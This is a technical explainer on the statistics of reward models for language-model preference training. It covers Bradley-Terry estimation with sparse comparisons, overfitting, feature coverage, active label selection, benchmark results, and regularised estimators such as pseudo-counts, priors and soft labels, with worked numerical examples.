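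Real labellers don't compare all pairs equally often. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, allow for this by treating the comparison graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire of resistance 1. The error in a score gap depends partly on the resistance between the two options. A hundred direct comparisons are like a hundred wires in parallel, which have a total resistance of 1/100. If labellers compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, the two resistances add to 1/50, so the labels are about as informative about A versus C as 50 direct comparisons.

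If labellers compare B with C only once, the resistance between A and C rises to 1.01, and extra labels on A and B cannot bring it below 1. The error bound also has a second term, which grows when the graph is easy to cut into two parts. When the pairs are chosen at random, the guarantee depends on the pair least likely to be compared. The probability of comparing that pair has to exceed the (ln n)/n threshold by a logarithmic factor, however often labellers compare the others.

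### One label against a thousand

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show how a rare comparison can spoil the estimate from a large dataset. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, and option 1 with option 3 once.

The thousand labels give an accurate estimate of the gap between options 1 and 2, with a standard error of 0.07. The single label comparing options 1 and 3 favours option 1 with probability 0.73 and option 3 with probability 0.27. If it favours option 1, the estimate puts option 1 infinitely far above option 3, so the order is right but the size of the gap is badly wrong. If it favours option 3, the estimate puts option 3 infinitely far above option 1, and a policy trained hard on this estimate will always choose option 3 and get a true reward of 0 when it could have got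 1.

Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any number of labels n above 500, they choose a comparison distribution in which each label compares options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and options 1 and 2 otherwise. The chance that the dataset contains exactly one comparison with option 3 is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 0.36. The chance that option 3 wins that comparison is at least 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09. When they do, the average loss on new comparisons exceeds the loss of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount, because the fitted model gives probability 0 to a choice that people make 73% of the time, and the loss on such a choice is infinite.

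The figure of 0.09 understates the chance of an infinite loss. The loss is also infinite if option 1 wins the single comparison, because the model gives probability 0 to a choice that people make 27% of the time. Counting every dataset in which the comparisons with option 3 are unanimous raises the chance to about one half. Zhu and colleagues add that the chance approaches 1 as the number of rarely compared options grows.

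The loss becomes infinite only if training runs to the end. If training stops when option 3 is 10 points above option 1, the error raises the average loss in a dataset of 1,000 labels from 0.582 to about 0.589, because that pair accounts for a thousandth of the comparisons. A developer who watched only this average could easily miss the error, even though option 3 already ranks first.

This is compatible with the standard result, which Zhu and colleagues also prove, that maximum likelihood is consistent. Consistency means that the estimates converge to the true rewards as the number of labels grows, assuming the comparison distribution stays fixed. If one label in 1,000 compares options 1 and 3, then a million labels will include about 1,000 of these comparisons, and the estimate will be accurate. In the theorem, the comparison instead becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so the expected number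 of comparisons with option 3 is always one. Preference datasets probably resemble this more than the fixed case, because developers who collect more labels usually also add new prompts and answers.

### Unanimous labels and the KL penalty

The KL penalty cannot restrain an infinite gap. For a given reward, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). The two answers in a label therefore have the ratio

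π(rejected) / π(chosen) = π₀(rejected) / π₀(chosen) · exp( −gap/β )

Suppose the starting model writes both answers equally often and the reward gap between them is 1. With β = 0.1, the trained policy writes the chosen answer about 22,000 times as often as the rejected one. Strengthening the penalty to β = 1 reduces that ratio to about 2.7. But if the gap is infinite, exp(−gap/β) is zero for every β, so the policy never writes the rejected answer.

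*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) restates this argument for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. With one label per pair, the observed frequency of the chosen answer is 1, even if 40% of people would have preferred the other. Fitting that frequency exactly requires an infinite reward gap between the two answers, which under DPO means giving the rejected answer zero probability. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted.

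The argument applies to training that runs forever with no other limit on the scores. If training stops early, the gaps between the reward model's scores are finite and the penalty still works. How well it works depends on when training stopped and on the developer's choice of β.

### Language data as the extreme case

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the same formula. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from rival language models, uses it to rank the models. At the time, the site had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Each model had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is plenty to estimate one score per model.

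Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per answer than it would need to estimate each answer's score separately. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes on the order of N ln N comparisons. For the 320,000 answers in HH-RLHF, that is about 4 million, ignoring constant factors. The dataset has about 160,000, or one for every two answers.

Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparison graph breaks into disconnected pieces, as Fang and colleagues note. This is a bigger problem than the shortage of labels. In HH-RLHF, most pieces consist of one winner and one loser. If every answer had its own score, the estimated gap between the scores in each labelled pair would be infinite. The fitted model would predict every label perfectly but give no information about any other pair.

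Longer rankings don't solve this. The 36 labels from one contractor's ranking of nine InstructGPT answers were consistent with one another. The top answer won all eight of its comparisons, so Ford's condition failed just as it does with one label. The estimates would be finite only if labellers disagreed with one another or contradicted themselves.

Scoring every answer with one shared network avoids this problem only if the network learns from what the pairs have in common instead of memorising each pair.

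### A second pass over the data

On its first pass through a dataset, the network updates on each label once, before it can have memorised that pair. On a second pass, it may have memorised the pair and widen the gap without learning anything that applies elsewhere. Training encourages this because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Some of the memorised labels will also go against what most people think. If opinion were split in the same proportion on every pair, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would mean that about 16% of labels favoured the less popular answer. A network that memorised every label would put those pairs in the wrong order.

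Ouyang and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting in 2022. Zhu and colleagues reproduced it under controlled conditions. They replaced the human labels on pairs from HH-RLHF with labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, treating the scores of an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. When they trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels, the loss on unseen comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. The labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a wrong model of human choice can't have caused the overfitting. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, accuracy on unseen pairs fell much less.

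Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for why stopping early helps. If all options start with the same score, one step of training on the whole dataset changes each score in proportion to the option's wins minus its losses. In the unlucky version of their three-option example, if option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, it has 461 more wins than losses overall. Option 3 has only one more win than losses, so its score can't move far in one step and option 1 ranks first. The drawback is that an excellent answer that won its only comparison ranks below a mediocre one that won 510 out of 1,000. The explanation also assumes that each option's score changes separately, so it only roughly describes what happens in a network.

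Recent reports differ on how serious the problem is. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model trained on the same data a second time. Cohere responded by training in two stages on different data, with one pass in the first stage. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), one pass is still common, but several recent projects got strong results with two or more. Its researchers therefore tested one, two and three passes.

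## How does a reward model score answers that nobody has labelled?

A reward model can score a new answer because the answer shares features with others that labellers compared.

One pair in the kidney survey was a healthy light drinker aged 70 and a heavy drinker aged 30 who has had cancer. The three feature weights give the older patient a score of −2.42 and the younger one −2.03 − 1.23 = −3.26. The gap is 0.84, so the model predicts that 70% of people would choose the older patient. The direct fit, which has a separate strength for each profile, gives 66%. But the researchers could have estimated the three weights without asking about this pair, because many other pairs also differ in age, drinking or health.

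Feature weights also remove the need for a frequency table. The kidney survey had few enough pairs that every participant could see all of them. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are more than a million profiles and about 550 billion pairs, but the model still has only 20 weights.

### Rare features

The shortage of labels then moves from pairs to features. Labels hold information about a feature's weight only if some pairs differ in that feature. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the standard formula. If z is the list of differences between the two answers' features, and p is the probability of choosing one of them, the labels hold

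Information = Σ p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. With many labels, the inverse of this matrix gives the variances and covariances of the fitted weights.

Take a feature that varies independently of the others. Its difference is +1 or −1 if only one answer has the feature, and 0 if both or neither do. If all the weights are near zero, p is close to 0.5, so each pair that differs in the feature adds 0.25 to the information. With m such pairs, the standard error of the weight is 2/√m. For a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, this gives:

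| Pairs that differ in the feature | Standard error of its weight | Where 95% of predictions should fall if people are in fact indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| 0 | infinite | anywhere |

Suppose the rare feature is a warning that two medicines are dangerous together, and only ten pairs have one answer with the warning and one without. Even if people don't care about the warning, the fitted model could predict that 78% of them prefer answers with it, or that 78% prefer answers without it. Reducing the standard error of the warning's weight to 0.02 would take 10,000 pairs like this. If such pairs are still one in a thousand, that means collecting ten million labels.

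The weights of common features are also hard to estimate separately if the features usually occur together. Suppose the longer answer is also the politer one in 95% of pairs. The correlation between the difference in length and the difference in politeness is then 0.9, and 10,000 labels give a standard error of 0.02 for the sum of the two weights but 0.09 for the difference between them. The model can accurately predict that people will choose long, polite answers over short, rude ones, while its prediction for a short, polite answer against a long, rude one remains uncertain.

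### Errors in directions the data do not cover

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee of this kind. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features (in a language model, usually the network's internal features), with true weights θ*. Let S be the average of z zᵀ over the n labelled pairs, and let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood weights. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

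(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ (S + λI) (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C² · [ (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ]

Here C is a constant, I is the identity matrix, B is the largest size the weights may have, and λ is any positive number. L is the largest size of an answer's list of features, and γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a score gap of LB. When LB is 5, 1/γ² is about 23,000, so the bound is far too loose to estimate the actual error and is more useful for showing where errors can be large.

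Apart from the terms with λ, the left side is the average squared error in the predicted score gap over the labelled pairs. This average shrinks as labels accumulate, but it can be small even when the errors on pairs unlike the labelled ones are large. An error of 1 in the weight of the medicine warning changes the gap in only ten of 10,000 pairs, so it adds only 0.001 to the average. The bound therefore allows this weight an error about 32 times as large as it allows for a feature that differs in every pair (0.63 compared with 0.02). If a feature never differs, an error of any size in its weight adds nothing to the average, and the only limit on the weight is the assumption that no weights are larger than B.

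The data have the same kind of gap when many features differ together. In the example of length and politeness, the data contain many pairs in which the longer answer is also more polite, but very few in which it is less polite.

Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many labels there are. In these cases, the labels hardly cover the features of an answer, and the policy picks that answer because its estimated reward happens to be too high. They prove that lowering the estimated rewards of poorly covered answers avoids this problem if the data meet a condition on coverage.

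### What the theory of neural reward models assumes

A neural network has to learn its features as well as their weights. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) prove that a network's predicted choice probabilities still approach the true ones as labels accumulate. They measure the error with a capped loss because a single predicted probability of 0 could make an uncapped loss infinite.

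The proof assumes that a known function turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of d numbers, and that the true reward depends only on this embedding. If the embedding doesn't record whether a medical answer is correct, the network can't learn to reward correctness, however many labels it is trained on. The proof also assumes that the true probabilities change smoothly with the embedding and that training comes close to the best fit the network can reach.

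The guaranteed rate is slow when embeddings are long. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error falls as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of labels, d is the length of the embedding, and s is larger for smoother probabilities. If s is 4 and the embedding has 10 numbers, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many labels. With 1,000 numbers, it takes more than 10⁷⁵ times as many. Language models' embeddings often contain thousands of numbers, so the theorem can't explain why reward models work with the labels they have. They probably work because real text varies in far fewer ways than the length of the embedding allows. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about the features of meaningful prompts and answers.

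Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. If a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. A plain classifier may therefore be enough. It takes one answer at a time, learns to predict whether labellers chose or rejected it, and uses the predicted log-odds that it was chosen as the score. If it classifies both answers in a pair correctly, it also ranks them correctly, so the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order can't exceed the sum of its error rates on chosen and rejected answers.

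They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. The labels came from an existing reward model, with errors added. The same reward model then scored the answer that each trained model picked from 500. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that (about 16% wrong for InstructGPT, by the earlier estimate).

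The argument that only the order of scores matters holds for picking the best of 500 answers but not for RLHF, where the KL penalty makes the size of the gaps between scores matter too. A classifier's score for an answer also depends on which other answers it happened to be compared with, since a mediocre answer will often be preferred to bad ones.

### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two quantities that affect whether, and how much, labels on one set of pairs help a reward model order another set. One is the margin, the true gap in score between two answers. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the margin, so it can make larger errors on pairs with wide margins and still order them correctly.

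Connectivity describes how well the labelled pairs cover the differences among the test answers. Let f and g be any two score functions that the model could learn. Connectivity is the smallest value that this ratio can take:

(average squared difference between the gaps under f and under g, over labelled pairs) / (variance of f − g among test answers to the same prompt)

If connectivity is close to zero, two score functions can nearly agree on all the labelled pairs but disagree on the test answers, so the labels provide little basis for choosing between them. When the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures coverage in the worst-covered direction. If the test answers vary as much in the medicine warning as in a feature that differs in every labelled pair, the ratio for the warning is a thousand times lower than for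 that feature. When each option has its own score, connectivity is equivalent to a standard measure of how hard the comparison graph is to cut in two.

The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · complexity / (k² · connectivity)

D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the dataset gets larger. The bound holds with high probability if the model can represent the true scores. The subtracted term limits the share of pairs on which the error in the gap exceeds k. For example, suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the average squared error in the gap is at most 0.05. Then at most 0.05/0.5² = 20% of pairs can have an error above 0.5, so accuracy is at least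 90% − 20% = 70%. Doubling the connectivity halves the limit on the average squared error and raises the guaranteed accuracy to 80%.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on 16 artificial items whose true scores they knew. They replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest margins. A network trained on the new scores ordered more pairs correctly, though the advantage shrank as labels accumulated. They then varied which answers appeared as the losers. When the losers were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good, connectivity fell and accuracy was poor, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

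They also compared four real datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit answers, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They took 10,000 pairs from each dataset and, for each set, fitted a weighted sum of the features of a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested every fit on the same UltraFeedback pairs, using labels from another reward model.

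| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy needs both wide margins and high connectivity. SHP beats the two safety datasets despite its narrow margins because its connectivity is higher, and UltraFeedback beats SHP because its margins are wider. These results fit the theory, but four datasets can hardly test it, because with two explanatory quantities and no fixed rule for weighing one against the other, most orderings of four accuracies would also have fitted. HH-RLHF has a wider margin and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF, so it should have done better, but it did slightly worse, by a difference small enough to be chance. UltraFeedback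 also had the advantage that its test pairs came from the same source as its training pairs. The clearest result is that 10,000 labels from another source lowered accuracy by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

### Which pair to label next

A developer who can collect only a few more labels would want them for the most informative pairs. For estimating a single score gap, the most informative pairs are near-ties. A label provides 0.25 units of information when opinion is evenly split, but only 0.05 when the gap is 3. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) follows this reasoning and uses a method that looks for near-ties.

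But scoring new answers requires accurate feature weights, and a near-tie between two almost identical answers gives almost no information about them. Suppose the score depends on one feature with a weight of 1. A label on a pair that differs by 0.1 in this feature gives 0.1² × 0.25 = 0.0025 units of information about the weight. A difference of 1 gives 0.20 units, 2.4 gives the maximum of 0.44, and 5 gives only 0.17. The best pair is therefore one on which about 92% of people agree. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend pairs whose features differ widely but whose rewards differ only moderately. To select them, they recommend D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the batch's information matrix and so makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. In their tests of eight selection rules with three language models, classical designs applied to the network's last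 layer performed best.

These calculations need an estimate of p, which depends on the reward the labels are meant to reveal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that the methods often replace the reward model with a local approximation, and that researchers haven't fully studied how well the approximation works for deep networks. There is still a theoretical case for choosing prompts carefully. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) constructs an example in which prompts are picked at random and the trained policy falls short of the best one by a fixed amount.

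Methods for choosing which answers to label have had mixed results in practice. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, then used estimated rewards and their uncertainty to choose two answers for an AI judge to compare. They trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of unfamiliar prompts. Random pairs gave a score of 0.57. Choosing the most uncertain pair gave 0.59, a difference within the range they attribute to chance. Two older methods that favour the best answers did worse than random, scoring 0.51 and 0.52. Their new method, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair that could plausibly have the largest gap in quality and scored 0.63.

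Choosing pairs of answers that clearly differ is almost the opposite of looking for near-ties. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that clear differences give less noisy labels, and that older methods kept pairing two strong answers. Their gains were larger when they trained policies directly on the labels with DPO. With DeltaUCB or a similar method, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. But the judge gave each answer marks and chose the one with the higher total, so the labels may have been more consistent than people's would be.

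Choosing pairs with wide gaps in estimated reward didn't help in every experiment. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train models with up to 7 billion parameters on their own newly written answers. Its active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest estimated gap in reward. The resulting models won hardly any more comparisons than those trained with random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. The active method did seem to prevent some failures in Gemma-2B, a small model whose general abilities collapsed in some of the random runs. All the candidate answers came from the model in training, so they probably varied less than answers from 30 different models, leaving the active method less to choose from.

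The choice of rule also matters in robotics. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 labelled comparisons each. They tried three rules for selecting which comparisons to label, each with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five.

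Information gain distinguishes two reasons for predicting an even split. If every plausible reward model predicts 50%, people probably disagree and another label will reveal little. If half the plausible models predict 95% and half predict 5%, one label will help to rule out half of them, and the expected gain is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. The labels in the main experiments came from a simulated person with a single set of preferences. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted choices well, which they attributed to differences in those people's preferences.

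### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

A reward model that is accurate on held-out pairs from its training dataset may still be inaccurate on other kinds of text. *RewardBench* (2024) tested models on chat, reasoning and safety prompts chosen to be unlike their training data. But later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

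*RewardBench 2*, released in 2025, is harder than the original benchmark. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original, partly because guessing is right 25% of the time with four answers, compared with 50% with the original's two. The table compares the highest-scoring model with a much larger one that the benchmark's developers trained.

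| Domain | What the reward model must recognise | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Allen Institute reward model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | the answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 81.3 |
| Precise instructions | the answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | the correct solution | 77.6 | 69.9 |
| Safety | the right decision to help or refuse | 96.7 | 88.4 |
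| Focus | the answer that stays on the question | 98.4 | 86.5 |
| Ties | that several answers are equally correct | 81.2 | 88.3 |

The 21 highest-scoring systems, some of them general language models acting as judges, were 88% to 97% accurate on safety but only 35% to 66% accurate on precise instructions. Part of this difference may arise because some features are rare in the training data. Preference datasets contain many pairs in which one answer refuses and the other doesn't, but probably very few in which the answers differ mainly in their use of the letter u. The ties domain tests for a different error. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer.

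Scores on *RewardBench 2* correlate strongly with results when a system uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers. They predict results less well in RLHF, where a high-scoring reward model can still produce a poor policy if the two come from different families of language model.

Melikidze and colleagues found a more extreme case of data that are useful for one purpose and poor for another. One method they tested, DeltaQwen, needs no judge because it always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and labels the larger model's answer as better. Policies trained on these pairs by DPO improved more than those from any other method, but a reward model trained on the same pairs scored only 0.39 on RewardBench 2, against 0.57 for random pairs. The researchers attribute the low score to a lack of variety. All the pairs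 differed in the same way, so the reward model could fit them by learning to recognise the larger model's writing, which is little help when both answers come from good models and one contains a factual error.

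## Which estimators do better when labels are sparse?

Some cases will have only a few labels however well a developer chooses which pairs to label, but the developer can also change the estimator. The unlucky version of the three-option example can be used to test each change. In that example, a thousand labels put option 1 about 1 point above option 2, but a single misleading label puts option 3 infinitely far above option 1, although option 3 is really 1 point worse. A better estimator should at least make this gap finite, and ideally it would rank option 1 first.

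### Pseudo-counts

The simplest remedy is to add a few invented choices in each direction. If labellers chose A w times and B l times, the estimates become

P(A over B) = (w + c) / (w + l + 2c),  gap = ln( (w + c) / (l + c) )

Setting c = 1 gives Laplace's rule. With c = ½, option 3's lead over option 1 becomes ln(1.5/0.5) = 1.10, and with c = 1 it becomes ln 2 = 0.69. The gap between options 1 and 2 changes by only about 0.001 or 0.002, because a thousand real labels far outnumber the invented ones. But option 3 still ranks first for any c, since 1 + c is more than c.

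*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) relates pseudo-counts to prior beliefs about the probability. With c = 1, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before any labels arrive. With c = 0, every gap is equally plausible, so a gap of 1,000 is as plausible as a gap of 1. Maximum likelihood implicitly makes this assumption, which is why its estimate can be infinite after one label.

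With more than two options, the result depends on which pairs get the invented choices. If options 2 and 3 also get half a win each against one another, option 3's lead over option 1 falls from 1.10 to 0.40, because the invented choices link option 3 to the weak option 2. With c above about 1.08 on every pair, option 1 takes the lead. The estimate therefore depends on which other options are in the dataset. Whelan thinks that adding an option nobody has compared should not change conclusions about the others, and shows numerically that it does when every pair gets the same number of invented choices.

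Another version avoids the problem by giving each option c wins and c losses against one fictitious opponent with a score of 0. Every option has then beaten and lost to the same opponent, so Ford's condition always holds, and ordinary maximum-likelihood software can fit the enlarged dataset. Whelan reports that Buttler used this method with c = ½ in 1993. In the three-option example, it puts option 3 ahead by 1.12 with c = ½ and by 0.61 with c = 1. The invented results outweigh one real label, and option 1 regains first place, only when c exceeds about 3.1.

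### A Gaussian prior on each score

A Gaussian prior assumes that scores come from a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ². The most probable scores are then those that maximise

ℓ(r) − Σᵢ r(i)² / (2τ²)

where ℓ is the log-likelihood. Statisticians call the second term a ridge penalty. It guarantees a finite estimate whatever the labels, as Fang and colleagues note. This prior also satisfies all four of Whelan's requirements. It treats every option alike, reversing all the wins and losses simply reverses the scores, its probabilities add up to 1, and uncompared options don't affect the others.

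The penalty changes the win-matching rule. At the peak, each option's observed and predicted wins now differ in proportion to its score:

W(i) − Σⱼ n(i, j) · P(i over j) = r(i) / τ²

This equation gives the prior variance at which options 1 and 3 tie. Summed over all options, the left side is zero, because every comparison has exactly one winner, both in the data and in the prediction. The scores must therefore also sum to zero. If options 1 and 3 share a score a, then option 2 scores a − 1, because the thousand labels hold its gap to option 1 at almost exactly 1. So a + a + (a − 1) = 0, and a = 1/3. Option 3 has one observed win and, in a tie, half a predicted win, which gives

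1 − 1/2 = (1/3) / τ²,  so τ² = 2/3

A smaller prior variance pulls option 3's score closer to zero, so option 1 stays on top only if the variance is below 2/3. This is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the squared scores with a weight above 0.75.

| Prior variance | Option 3's lead over option 1 after one win | Wins minus losses option 3 needs to rank first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.74 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.91 | 1 |
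| 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −0.33 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −0.41 | 7 |

Common default priors are weaker than the threshold. A fictitious opponent with c = 1 corresponds to a bell-shaped prior with a variance of about 3.3, according to *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (2017). That variance is five times too large to rank option 1 first here. The three true rewards of 1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.22, so a developer who knew this could choose a prior that gives the right order.

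The same prior would keep option 3 from ranking first even if it were truly better. Suppose its true reward is 2 and it wins its only comparison. The labels are the same as in the unlucky case, so the estimate is too, and a prior strong enough to correct for a misleading label will also discount an accurate one. With a prior variance of 0.1, option 3 would need seven more wins than losses to rank first. If it beats option 1 73% of the time, that takes about 15 comparisons, which means collecting about 15,000 labels when one in a thousand involves option 3.

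For a reward model built on features, the prior applies to the weights. If m pairs differ in a feature and its weight is small, the prior multiplies the estimated weight by about

(m/4) / (m/4 + 1/τ²)

With τ² = 1, a feature that differs in 1,000 pairs keeps 99.6% of its estimated weight. The warning about two dangerous medicines, which differed in ten pairs, keeps 71%. A feature that differs in one pair keeps 20%, and a feature that never differs gets a weight of zero. Zero is not a cautious default for a feature like the warning, because the reward model would then give no credit for warning a patient.

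### Partial pooling

Partial pooling replaces the fixed centre and variance of the prior with values estimated from the data. It suits labels that fall into groups, such as types of prompt. If a group has n labels, its estimate is

w · (the group's own estimate) + (1 − w) · (the overall mean),  w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance of a single label and τ² is now the variance of the true values among groups. The estimates for small groups therefore move most of the way to the overall mean, while those for large groups hardly move.

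Suppose people generally prefer the longer of two answers, with average log-odds of 1, and the log-odds have a variance of 0.25 across prompt types. One label has a noise variance of about 5, so the weight on a prompt type's own n labels is w = n/(n + 20). For questions about combining medicines, labellers chose the longer answer in only three of ten comparisons, which gives log-odds of −0.85. Here w is one third, so the pooled estimate is 0.38 and the model predicts that 59% of people will choose the longer answer. If they had chosen it in 300 of 1,000 comparisons, w would be 0.98 and the prediction would be 31%, close to the observed 30%.

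Pooling works well if rare groups resemble common ones, but some groups may be rare because they are unusual. Someone asking about medicines may want a short, clear answer for reasons that don't apply to most prompts, and ten labels are too few to override the assumption that people want the same things from medical answers as from others. The developer could pool medical questions only with other questions about safety, which would help if people judge both the same way.

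The three-option example has too little data to estimate τ², because only one gap has enough labels to indicate how much scores vary. With hundreds of options, each with enough comparisons, a developer could estimate τ² reasonably well. If the estimate equaled the true variance of 0.22, option 3 would score 0.31 below option 1.

### Vote counts as soft labels

A soft label is a probability that replaces the usual 0 or 1 as the training target. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, calculate one for each pair from the number of votes for each answer:

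θ̂ = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

This is the pseudo-count formula again, usually with c = 1. Training then maximises

θ̂ · ln P(1 over 2) + (1 − θ̂) · ln P(2 over 1)

which has its peak at a finite gap of ln( θ̂ / (1 − θ̂) ). Their example comes from a Reddit discussion about halving the sugar in a cheesecake. An explanation of how sugar balances the other ingredients scored 101 points, and three personal anecdotes scored 15, 14 and 9.

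| Votes | Usual target | Soft label | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 14 to 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15 to 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

For options 1 and 3, the single vote gives a soft label of 2/3 and a lead of 0.69, as with Laplace's rule. But the loss weights every pair equally, however many votes it has. When the scores start equal, the gradient from the thousand-vote pair is only 1.4 times as large as the gradient from the one-vote pair, compared with 462 times in ordinary maximum likelihood. Equal weighting doesn't change the final fit if each pair's gap can be fitted separately, but in a shared network a few votes can have a large effect on the scores of many other answers.

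Cho and colleagues added vote-based soft labels to DPO and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained models' answers with those of the models they started from. With LLaMA 7B, ordinary DPO won 33% of comparisons on unfamiliar prompts, while the soft-label version won 55%. With Pythia 2.8B, the figures were 56% and 57%. The gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers kept growing during ordinary DPO training but levelled off with soft labels.

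They also tested DPO with the same soft label for every pair, which needs no vote counts. On LLaMA 7B, a fixed target of 0.7 won 52%, so most of the gain seems to come from softening the labels rather than from using vote counts. On Pythia 2.8B, however, fixed soft labels did worse than ordinary DPO. Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, in which case the formula with c = 1 also amounts to a fixed soft label, giving every pair a target of 2/3.

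The win rate depended heavily on c. On Pythia 2.8B, it was 49% with c = 0.3, 57% with c = 1, 53% with c = 10 and 48% with c = 30. The researchers chose c = 1 from results on the same unfamiliar prompts that they used for the main comparison, so that comparison probably overstates the method's performance.

The formula also assumes that each vote is a choice between the two answers. Reddit users vote on comments separately, and the dataset's scores are upvotes minus downvotes plus one, so scores of 14 and 9 don't mean that 23 people compared the two comments. For a second dataset, where GPT-4 had given each answer a mark out of ten, Cho and colleagues used 2 to the power of the mark as the vote count. Marks of 8 and 7 become 256 and 128 votes, which give a soft label of 0.67. Because nobody cast these votes, their number doesn't measure how much evidence there is.

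### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels gradually during training, in a method they call iterative data smoothing. Each round first updates the model's parameters θ and then the labels:

θ ← θ − α · ∇L(θ, y)
yᵢ ← (1 − κ) · yᵢ + κ · P_θ(aᵢ over bᵢ)

Here L is the average cross-entropy loss, yᵢ is the label for the comparison of aᵢ with bᵢ, and α and κ set how fast the parameters and labels change, respectively. If κ = 0.1, a label of 1 that the model predicts with probability 0.6 becomes 0.96 in the next round.

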